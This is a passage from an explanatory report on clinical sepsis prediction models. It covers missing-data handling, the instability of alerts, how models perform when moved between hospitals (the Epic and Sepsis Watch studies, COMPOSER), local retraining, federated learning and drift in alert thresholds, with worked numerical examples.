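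Nurses who confirm each reading filter out many artefacts but can introduce other errors. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* compared charted values with bedside readings for 27 children. Most agreed, but a few differed greatly, perhaps because someone had typed a heart rate into the breathing rate field.

Many research tables avoid the problem by keeping only the median of each hour's readings. Suppose a monitor records a patient's mean arterial pressure once a minute:

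| Minutes past the hour | Reading (mm Hg) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | 74 | true pressure |
| 40 to 54 | 58 | true pressure, a fall lasting 15 minutes |
| 55 to 59 | 180 | artefact while a nurse flushes the line |

The median is 74, so the hour looks uneventful in the training table. A live model that reads the latest value would receive 58 if it ran at 45 minutes past and 180 if it ran on the hour. Its training data contained no false readings like the 180, so its response is unpredictable. The median also hides the real fall in pressure, which is low enough for a SOFA point. Many short abnormalities probably don't matter, but *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* notes that even transient ones can help to predict a patient's outcome. The table also doesn't show whether the 74 summarises sixty readings or is the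 only reading taken before the sensor came loose.

### Filling the gaps

Laboratory values are often missing from intensive-care data. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, counted the gaps in the public data from the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, which cover 40,336 intensive-care patients and 1.55 million hours. On average, 71.9% of the values were missing. Of the 26 laboratory tests, 25 had no result in more than 90% of the hours, and the other, glucose, had none in 83%. The median interval between consecutive measurements was five hours, and the longest was 326 hours.

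The following example shows how the usual ways of handling a gap change a score. At 15:00, a patient's only lactate result, 3.1 mmol/L, is six hours old. The average lactate in the training data is 1.8, and the alert threshold is 0.10. The model is a logistic regression like the one in the first section, and its weighted sum is

z = −3.6 + 0.5 × lactate

where −3.6 includes the patient's other measurements, which stay fixed.

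| Method | What the model receives | z | Risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the last value forward | 3.1 | −2.05 | 0.11 | yes |
| Population mean | 1.8 | −2.70 | 0.06 | no |
| Mean plus a missingness indicator | 1.8 and a flag for "no result this hour", weight −0.2 | −2.90 | 0.05 | no |
| Last value plus time since measurement | 3.1 and "6 hours", weight −0.05 an hour | −2.35 | 0.09 | no |
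| Model that accepts gaps | an empty cell | – | 0.05 | no |

The last row is a decision tree with a single split. It gives a risk of 0.15 when lactate is above 2 and 0.05 otherwise. In the training data, outcomes for patients without a lactate result were closer to those of the low-lactate group, so the tree puts missing values in that group. In practice the developer fits a new model for each method, so the weights would differ and the gaps between the scores could be wider or narrower.

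Which score is best depends on the patient's current lactate, which the record doesn't contain. If fluids have lowered it to 1.4, the model would give a risk of 0.05 with the true value, so the first method's alert is false. If it has risen to 5.0, the model would give a risk of 0.25, and only the first method raises an alert.

More elaborate methods estimate the missing value from the patient's other measurements, using a chain of regressions or a neural network. Whether any method works depends on why the value is missing. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) distinguishes values missing completely at random, as when a laboratory drops a tube, from those whose absence depends only on recorded data, as when a protocol requires lactate only if blood pressure is low. A value is missing not at random when its absence depends on something unrecorded, such as a nurse's impression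 that the patient looks well. This is common in intensive care, and estimates from the recorded values cannot fully correct for it.

The reasons measurements are missing can also change between training and use, which *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls missingness shift. This can happen when a developer trains on measurements that the live system won't have. The paper describes a choice between predictions that take into account which measurements are missing and predictions that ignore this. The first kind uses more information and should be more accurate while the pattern of missing measurements stays the same, but the second stays valid when the pattern changes.

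### Test orders as information

The pattern of missing values is informative because staff test the patients they are worried about. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, including outpatients. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Siddappa and colleagues cite an intensive-care study in which indicators of missingness alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.68. Chung and colleagues trained a language model on records stripped of all values, leaving only the names and times of tests and reports. The model could still predict death in hospital, and patients who died had more tests and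 notes.

This signal is especially useful to a sepsis model because the label itself depends partly on doctors' suspicion. But it stays reliable only while testing habits stay the same. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to z whenever staff have ordered a lactate in the past hour, and the hospital then introduces routine lactate tests every six hours. A stable patient with z = −2.70 and a risk of 0.06 jumps to −1.90, or 0.13, at each routine test, and crosses the threshold four times a day. On a short-staffed night shift, staff order fewer tests, so sick patients' scores fall. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that the timing and type of test orders vary between clinicians and regions, and that differences in how hospitals measure patients can damage calibration in particular.

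Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested how well the signal holds up outside the training data. The models used the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital, not sepsis. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data, adding information in steps, and then tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals in the eICU database.

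| Information given to the model | AUROC, same hospital | AUROC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends, severity and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patient's measurements improved predictions everywhere. The timing and frequency of measurements helped in Boston but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, and including them made predictions slightly worse when each hospital counted equally. Pike cites a 2026 study of sepsis deaths that found something similar.

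The features themselves don't seem to be the problem. When Pike trained the models on eICU, the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even with a training group as small as the original one. Training on data from many hospitals may help a model learn which patterns are general, although the databases also differ in other ways whose effects Pike could not separate.

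Models that used timing were also more sensitive to missing data. Pike deleted the final 12 hours of measurements, as a failed data feed would, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. The log loss, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes, rose by 0.032 for the model with timing features and by 0.007 for the model with trends only. It was about 0.30 for both on complete records. Retraining on thinned records restored the advantage of the timing features but made predictions on complete records worse.

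*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) found that, in MIMIC-III, models that ignored the pattern of measurement predicted less well and coped less well when that pattern changed. The paper proposes a neural network that predicts the timing of measurements along with survival. It also points out that a model can change the pattern once doctors adopt it. For instance, a sepsis alert that prompts a lactate test adds to the data a test order that the model caused.

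A hospital can estimate how badly a change in test-ordering habits could affect a diagnostic model before the change happens. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) does this by searching a test set of 10,000 patients for the subgroup of a given size on which the model performs worst, allowing only the pattern of test orders to change.

### How the filling method changes the alert list

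Siddappa and colleagues tested whether different ways of filling gaps lead to alerts on the same patients. They compared nine filling methods and a tree-based model that accepts gaps. For each, they trained the same type of model with the same settings on 28,235 patients from the challenge data, then took each patient's highest score in a separate test group of 12,101. They flagged the top 10% (1,211 patients) under each method to keep the number of alerts equal.

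They measured the agreement between two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share seven patients, they contain 13 different patients, and the index is 7/13, or 0.54.

| Methods compared | Difference in AUROC | Jaccard index | Share of each list that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one neural network | under 0.001 | 0.75 | 14% |
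| Mean and model that accepts gaps | 0.008 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Mean and a recurrent neural network | 0.007 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Recurrent network and a masked autoencoder | 0.010 | 0.52 | 32% |
| Last value carried forward and mean | 0.012 | 0.45 | 38% |
| Last value carried forward and masked autoencoder | 0.028 | 0.40 | 43% |

Eight of the methods fill gaps with an average or an estimate, which gives 28 pairs. In 22 of these pairs the AUROCs did not differ significantly, and the largest difference was 0.011. The Jaccard indices for these 22 pairs ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. If a hospital switched between such methods, 14% to 32% of its alerts could therefore be for different patients, with almost no change in the AUROC. The methods disagreed more when the hospital allowed fewer alerts, and at an alert rate of 5% the lowest index was 0.31.

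Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. The two versions in the first row differ only in the random noise they use, yet 14% of their lists differ. Siddappa and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the study doesn't show how much two runs of the same method would disagree. The choice of method seems to add to an instability that is already there.

Most of the patients who joined or left the lists did not have sepsis. At the 10% alert rate, the PPV was between 26% and 30% for every method, so switching methods mostly replaces some false alarms with others. Of the 880 patients with sepsis in the test group, carrying values forward and the averaged neural network both flagged the same 249. Carrying forward alone flagged another 111 and the network alone flagged another 74, so the choice between them determined whether about one septic patient in five was flagged.

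Carrying the last value forward gave the highest AUROC, 0.816 compared with 0.804 for the mean, and the most distinctive list of patients. Siddappa and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the last result tends to be abnormal, and carrying it forward preserves a real warning. Alternatively, one bad result early in the stay may keep a patient's score high long after the patient has recovered. The timing of the alerts gives some reason for caution. Among septic patients whom only this method caught, the median first alert came five hours before the first hour labelled septic, compared with 22 to 26 hours for patients whom both methods caught.

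The study deliberately left out missingness indicators and time since the last measurement. It also applied the neural networks to each hour separately, although some of them work best on whole stays. Changing either choice could change the ranking of the methods. Siddappa and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new alert lists whenever a hospital changes this step, which is easy because it needs no sepsis labels.

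### Scores that cross the threshold and back

The method used to fill missing values also affects how steady a patient's score is. In the lactate example, suppose the result of 3.1 reaches the model in time for the 10:00 run, and the model fills empty cells with the population mean of 1.8. The risk rises from 0.06 at 09:00 to 0.11 at 10:00, then returns to 0.06 at 11:00, when the cell is empty again. The alert appears and disappears within an hour, although only the table has changed. If the model carries the last value forward instead, the alert stays on until the next lactate result, which may switch it off just as suddenly. An artefact in blood pressure can also switch an alert on and off, as can a small true change in a patient whose score is close to the threshold.

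Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, propose two measures of this instability. Their stability score takes pairs of predictions for one patient no more than ten minutes apart, a limit they chose with clinical experts, and averages the rate of change:

stability = average of |score at t − score at t′| / |t − t′|

If a patient's scores are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.07 at five-minute intervals, the rates of change between the three pairs of scores are 0.008, 0.010 and 0.001 a minute, and their average is 0.006. A lower average is better. The other measure counts flips, the times when the score crosses the alert threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 0.10, this patient has two flips.

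The sepsis test used about 11,000 emergency-department visits, not intensive-care stays, and a prediction horizon of 90 minutes. Sepsis followed in 3.6% of the visits. The number of flips is an average per patient at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | AUROC | Stability score | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.69 | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, trained on patient records | 0.64 or 0.66 | 0.015 | 1.10 |
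| GPT-2 that first forecasts the next measurements | 0.66 | 0.0001 | 1.15 |
| Mamba (a sequence model) | 0.61 | 0.042 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, a general language model | 0.55 or 0.62 | 0.14 | 2.94 |

The paper gives two AUROCs for some models, but its stability scores are consistent throughout. No model was best on every measure. The random forest had the highest AUROC and fairly steady predictions, while the predictions of the forecasting version of GPT-2 barely changed from minute to minute. The tree-based models receive summary statistics of 30 measurements, so one new value has little effect. Qwen3 was the least stable model on all six prediction tasks. It was not trained for these tasks, so its result may not apply to newer or specially trained language models.

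The two measures can disagree. The forecasting GPT-2 had by far the best stability score but more flips than either tree-based model, perhaps because a nearly flat score close to the threshold can still cross it. The number of flips also depends on the threshold, which hospitals often set far below 0.5. A model that gave every patient the same risk all day would have a perfect stability score. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish erratic changes from real deterioration, and that it tends to be worse in data with more frequent measurements.

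Raising an alert only after two consecutive scores above the threshold is a simple way to suppress flips. For a model that runs every 15 minutes, this delays each alert by at least 15 minutes. In the hourly example with the population mean, this rule would suppress the alert on the raised lactate altogether, because the result affects only one run.

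## Moving a model to another hospital or unit

A hospital that buys a sepsis model usually gets one trained on other hospitals' patients. Because its own patients, laboratory and record system differ from those at the other hospitals, the model may rank patients by sepsis risk less accurately, raise more false alerts or need a different alert threshold.

### What differs between hospitals

A model's results can differ between hospitals with different patient mixes, even if it performs the same on each type of patient. For example, a hypothetical model might raise false alerts on 2% of emergency patients with minor complaints and 30% of patients recovering from major surgery. At a community hospital where 80% of the patients without sepsis have minor complaints and 20% are surgical, the false-alert rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30%, or 7.6%, so specificity is about 92%. At a referral centre with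 the proportions reversed, the false-alert rate is 24.4% and specificity is about 76%.

Laboratory practice determines which test results a model has and how early it gets them. Some emergency departments have a blood count within an hour of a patient's arrival and others don't. The differences between units can be even larger. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* notes that ward staff record fewer vital signs and order fewer tests than staff in emergency departments or intensive care. A model moved from intensive care to a ward therefore has many more missing values to fill in.

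Hospitals also code the same measurement differently. Lactate is item 50813 in the Boston laboratory table, but another hospital will have its own code, or several if it measures lactate on handheld devices, blood-gas analysers and a central machine. Someone has to match every input by hand. If they miss a difference in units, a normal creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL reaches the model as 97, its value in µmol/L, which looks like total kidney failure. The hospital has to do this matching for its live feed as well as its old records. In *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (STAT News, 2025), Weissman, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, said that data sources are "totally different when they're moved to real time".

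### Version 2 of the Epic model at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic model on live data at four US health systems, each of which had first trained it on its own past patients. They used the same Sepsis-3 label at every site. The study covered 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025, and 7,401 of them (3.3%) involved sepsis. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of septic patients before onset.

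| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | one referral centre | one referral centre | six, academic and community | one safety-net hospital |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Share of sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
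| AUROC per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median lead time to onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Alerts per true alert, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Septic encounters excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

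The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely use another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its septic patients. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would catch more than 60% but get more false alerts. Even after local training, the four sets of scores were not on a common scale.

The site with the best AUROC did not have the best PPV. MetroHealth's false-alert rate was a third of Oregon's (4% compared with 12%), but sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a smaller share of its alerts were true.

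The PPV in the table counts each patient once. When Wong and colleagues judged every 15-minute score instead, staff would have had to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each alert followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The range was 24 to 69 for sepsis within four hours and 4 to 8 for sepsis at any time in the rest of the stay. They suggest that the last range suits decisions about the whole stay, such as adding a patient to a watchlist. Sensitivity was also lower per score than the 60% per patient, because one high score is enough to count a patient as caught. Only 22% to 42% of the scores in the 12 hours before onset passed the threshold.

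Wong and colleagues calculated the 60% sensitivity without patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no complete blood count available. Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count because they vary too much, so these patients had no usable score. If they count as missed, the sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory. Staff may have recognised many of these patients on arrival, but the model could not have helped with any of them.

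Wong and colleagues offer three explanations for the differences between sites. The model probably detects sepsis that patients already have when they arrive better than sepsis that begins in hospital. Patients at the two referral centres were sicker and stayed longer. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they can run a blood count. Four sites are too few to separate these explanations, since the referral centres had both sicker patients and sepsis that began later.

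Short visits probably explain some of the difference too, as they did at Mass General Brigham. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth and roughly a day or more at the referral centres. The higher AUROC at Emory and MetroHealth therefore does not show that the model would better identify sepsis among their admitted patients.

Researchers who audited accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity found that it varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and saw no other major differences.

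The alerts may also have inflated the study's results by prompting some of the cultures and antibiotics that define the label. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because all four systems had already used version 1 for alerts, and the sepsis rate did not change after the switch. That is reasonable, but a stable rate doesn't rule out a change in when staff ordered the tests. The study reports no separate results for intensive care. It also can't show what local training contributed, because every site trained the model locally.

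### Version 1 and Epic's reply

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse than version 2 at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 0.07 to 0.14. Its results still matter because more than 100 organisations were using it in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2.

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) evaluated version 1 separately at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from the Lyons team and report them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

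| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model was barely better than chance at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. It did best where sepsis was rarest, but there was no clear trend among the five hospitals in between. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Lyons and colleagues thought sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals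 with less severe cases. If so, the hospitals most like a large intensive care unit would benefit least.

Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from the University of Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported for version 1. The average is a poor guide to any one hospital because 99.7% of the variation between the results was beyond what chance would produce. The two Michigan studies also overlap.

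An Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested first-generation models. The spokesperson also said that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools, and that the current sepsis model, which Wong and colleagues validated at four health systems, has built-in local training. All three sepsis studies in the meta-analysis did test version 1. But the four-system study still found large differences between sites after local training, with thresholds ranging from 14 to 37.

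The performance of Duke's Sepsis Watch model varied less when it was moved to other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Across four sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, so false alerts would still outnumber true ones at most useful thresholds.

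Valan and colleagues conclude that the model is portable. The evidence supports this for moves between emergency departments, though four departments in one health system probably resemble one another more than the hospitals in the Epic studies did. In its account of the launch, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020), the Duke team acknowledges that it did not show how well the model works outside the emergency department.

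### Sepsis that begins in hospital

Sepsis can be harder to recognize in intensive care than in a waiting room, where most people have normal blood pressure and will go home. A patient who develops sepsis on the sixth day in intensive care may have had a fast heart rate, a raised white-cell count and a ventilator since the first day. Among the units at Mass General Brigham, for example, Dutta and colleagues found the lowest AUROC in intensive care.

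*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) shows that a measurement can help distinguish sepsis in one hospital service but not in another. The study compared septic and non-septic episodes in nine services of one institution, where an expert unit had confirmed each case of sepsis as it happened. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the variables differed significantly between the two groups, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. White-cell count, creatinine and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, each failed to distinguish the groups in some services. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine.

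A service with few episodes will produce fewer significant results regardless of the biology, so the gap between the two percentages may overstate the difference. But the fixed-rule scores did get worse in the services where their component measurements were weakest, while the machine-learning models were steadier.

The rarity of sepsis is a separate difficulty. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* (2023) describes SepsisFinder, a model whose average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve) was 0.595 in two-day hospital episodes, 0.023 in episodes longer than ten days and 0.021 for sepsis that began in hospital. The AUROC stayed within a similar range in these groups, so the model could still rank patients by risk. The average precision fell because long stays add many hours without sepsis, when false alerts can occur.

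Better inputs or training might improve how well the model ranks intensive-care patients by risk, but hospital-onset sepsis would still be uncommon, which keeps PPV low. Staff would have to accept a low PPV, raise the threshold and miss more cases, or limit alerts to patients at higher risk.

### Retraining on local patients

Local retraining means updating a model with the new hospital's own records. For version 2, Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. The smallest hospital in the nine-hospital study had 33,958 inpatient encounters in two and a half years. A hospital of that size could reach 35,000 sooner by adding emergency visits, but the model would then learn mostly from patients unlike those in intensive care.

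Nobody has published a direct comparison of version 2 with and without local training on the same patients. The nearest evidence comes from Tufts, where Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version. Its AUROC per patient fell within the range of the four systems that had trained locally. Its AUROC per prediction was lower, but they calculated that figure differently, so the comparison can't show how much local training helps.

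Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, ran a more controlled test with neural networks and 216,536 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, a Swiss database. They compared five ways of moving a model to a new database:

- using it unchanged
- continuing its training on the new patients
- training a new model on the new patients only
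- domain adaptation, which trains on both groups and pushes the network to represent them alike
- training one model on both groups combined

The comparison covered sites with no data of their own, up to 8,000 patient stays, 8,000 to 32,000, and more than 32,000. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained network's weights to the new patients, consistently did worse than the alternatives, although earlier studies had used it most. The Epic model is tree-based and updates differently, so the result may not apply to it. Still, a hospital that adapts a bought model should also train a simple one on its own records for comparison.

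### Training on many hospitals

A model trained on data from many hospitals is less likely to rely on the habits of one. Pike's work on predicting death in intensive care supports this, since the timing of measurements helped at new hospitals only when the training data came from many sites. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (2026) similarly reports that LiSep LSTM lost accuracy on patients from an Amsterdam intensive care unit, and that training on combined groups of patients made it more robust.

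Training a model on data from two hospital systems does not always ensure that it will work at a third. In the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, teams trained on two systems, and the five leading algorithms all scored worse at a third than an algorithm that never alerts.

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from combining their records, but federated learning lets them train a shared model without doing so. A central server sends every hospital the same model, each hospital trains it for a while on its own patients, and the server collects the new weights and averages them in proportion to each hospital's number of patients. If a hospital with 3,000 patients arrives at a lactate weight of 0.5 and one with 1,000 arrives at 0.8, the shared weight becomes (3,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.8) / 4,000, or 0.575. The server sends the averaged weights back to the hospitals, and the cycle repeats.

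*Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning* (Düsing and Cimiano, 2025) tested federated learning for 50 rounds on 28,610 patients from MIMIC-IV, treating the hospital's seven intensive care units as separate sites.

| Training | AUROC, all units | AUROC, neurological unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone | 0.761 | 0.614 |
| Federated | 0.806 | 0.634 |
| All records combined | 0.820 | 0.718 |

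Overall, federated learning achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that combining the records would have brought, but only a fifth in the neurological unit. Patients there are unusual because many have low coma scores from brain injuries, and an average over seven units mostly reflects the other six.

The test leaves out the hardest part of moving a model, because all seven units belong to one hospital and share a record system and central laboratory. Federated learning does not remove differences in coding, so every hospital in a real network would still have to match its variables to a common list. Düsing and Cimiano also filled gaps by interpolating between a patient's measurements, which uses the later measurement before anyone has taken it. A live system could not do that, so all three AUROCs are probably too high.

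### Abstaining on unfamiliar patients

A model can also give no score for unfamiliar patients, as COMPOSER does. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its three stages.

The first stage makes the model less dependent on how often a hospital takes measurements. COMPOSER multiplies each value, expressed as a distance from the average training patient, by

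f = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a weight that the model learns for each variable. A new result has f = 1. With α = 1, a six-hour-old result has f = 0.88 and a day-old one 0.54, so old values move gradually towards the average. The model takes account of a result's age but can't use frequent testing as a sign that staff are worried. A small neural network then compresses the patient's data into a list of 40 numbers.

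The second stage is conformal prediction, a statistical test of whether a new case resembles a reference set. COMPOSER keeps two reference sets from the training data, one of septic and one of non-septic examples. For each hour of a new patient's stay it takes these steps:

1. Add the new case to the septic reference set.
2. Calculate how unusual each case in the set is, by comparing its 40 numbers with those of every other case. The measure is the sum of the cosine similarities with the sign reversed, so a case that resembles few others scores high.
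3. Calculate p, the share of reference cases that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. Repeat with the non-septic set.
5. If p is above 0.05 for either set, pass the case to the third stage, which calculates the sepsis risk. Otherwise, label the hour "indeterminate".

Suppose the septic and non-septic reference sets have 100 cases each. If 2 septic and 12 non-septic cases are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.02 and 0.12, and the model scores the patient. If the counts are 2 and 3, the p-values are 0.02 and 0.03, and the model abstains.

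Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER in San Diego and tested it on past records from Emory. In intensive care, the AUROC was 0.953 on San Diego patients held back from training and 0.925 on 45,812 Emory patients, and the PPV fell from 38% to 24%. Sepsis was somewhat rarer at Emory, which accounts for part of the drop in PPV. These tests counted an alert as correct if sepsis began within 48 hours, a much longer horizon than in most of the studies above.

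They also compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network that used the same number of inputs. In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour and the ordinary network produced 0.296, a reduction of 85%. The reported PPVs are nearly the same, at 24.3% and 23.0%, but the ordinary network's PPV could not have been above 9%, because its specificity was 67% and sepsis followed in only about 3% of the hours. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain. It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from abstaining, because COMPOSER differs from the ordinary network in its first stage too.

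Across the three intensive-care groups, COMPOSER abstained from scoring 25% to 28% of non-septic hours and 12% to 14% of septic ones. The median share of septic patients who had every septic hour left unscored was 1.1%. Abstention rates were similar in San Diego and at Emory, so the test seems to have mainly filtered out incomplete or odd records rather than detected an unfamiliar hospital. A model could also lose accuracy at a new hospital without abstaining more, if patients there resemble those in the training data but the same measurements carry a different risk.

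Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what a nurse should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest separating these results by cause, so that a patient with too little data might get further tests. They also suggest that hospitals track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate scores and retrain the model when it rises.

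## Why alert thresholds drift

A hospital that adapts a sepsis model to its own patients also has to choose an alert threshold. It sets the threshold using past records and may keep it for years. As patients, tests and software change, the same threshold starts to give a different alert rate, PPV or sensitivity.

### Choosing the number

Developers score a group of past patients whose labels they know, calculate sensitivity and specificity at each possible threshold, and pick the one that meets a target. Wong and colleagues aimed for 60% sensitivity, which required a different threshold at each of their four sites. They collected their data immediately after each launch, so their results don't show how those thresholds perform later. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, instead used a predicted risk of 10%,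 which they considered clinically reasonable. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), researchers at two German hospitals chose the threshold at which the share of patients with the condition who were missed came closest to the share of patients without it who were falsely flagged. For sepsis, this gave predicted risks of 2.67% and 2.93%.

The alert system stores the threshold but not the target that the threshold was chosen to meet. The threshold keeps meeting that target only if sepsis stays as common as it was when the threshold was set and the scores of patients with and without sepsis keep the same distributions.

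### Two worked examples

Suppose sepsis becomes less common and nothing else changes. The model from the first section has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. With a prevalence of 10%, its PPV is about 0.37. At 5%, the same formula gives

0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.1825, or about 0.22.

If sepsis becomes half as common, true alerts among 1,000 patients fall from 80 to 40, while false ones rise from 135 to about 143. The total falls from 215 to 183, so a hospital that only counted alerts might think the system had improved. To restore the original positive predictive value (PPV) at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of 0.93. The effect is just as large when sepsis is already rare. At the threshold Tuttle and colleagues used, the specificity was 87.6% and the PPV was 14.5%, with sepsis in 3.3% of hospitalisations. If sepsis became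 half as common, the PPV would be about 8%.

In the second example, sepsis is as common as before, but every score rises. The shift is easiest to follow in log-odds, the weighted sum z from the earlier lactate example. Suppose the log-odds of patients without sepsis follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.6 above their mean. About 5.5% of these patients cross it. If every patient's log-odds rise by 0.3, the threshold is 1.3 above the new mean, and 9.7% cross it. The table covers 1,000 patients, including 100 with sepsis, whose log-odds have the same standard deviation and a mean 2 points higher than that of the other 900.

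| | Before | After a rise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Sensitivity | 66% | 76% |
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | 115 | 163 |
| PPV | 57% | 47% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A rise of 0.3 in the log-odds moves a predicted risk of 10% only to 13%, but the number of alerts grows by 42% while the AUROC stays the same.

### What changes in a hospital

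Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, list the causes of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. One of the simplest is season, because influenza peaks in winter and the share of patients with serious infections can rise and fall each year. They suggest retraining models to account for the season, or using different models at different times of year.

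New laboratory tests and devices can cause a shift like the one in the second example. Suppose a hospital replaces a handheld lactate device with a blood-gas analyser that reads 0.53 mmol/L higher, the larger of the two differences in the UK lactate study. If the model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each mmol/L, as in the earlier lactate example, the score of every patient with a lactate result rises by 0.27. Finlayson and colleagues describe a similar case in cardiology. Troponin tests detect a heart-muscle protein. Older versions were positive almost only after heart attacks, but newer, more sensitive ones are also positive in many other conditions.

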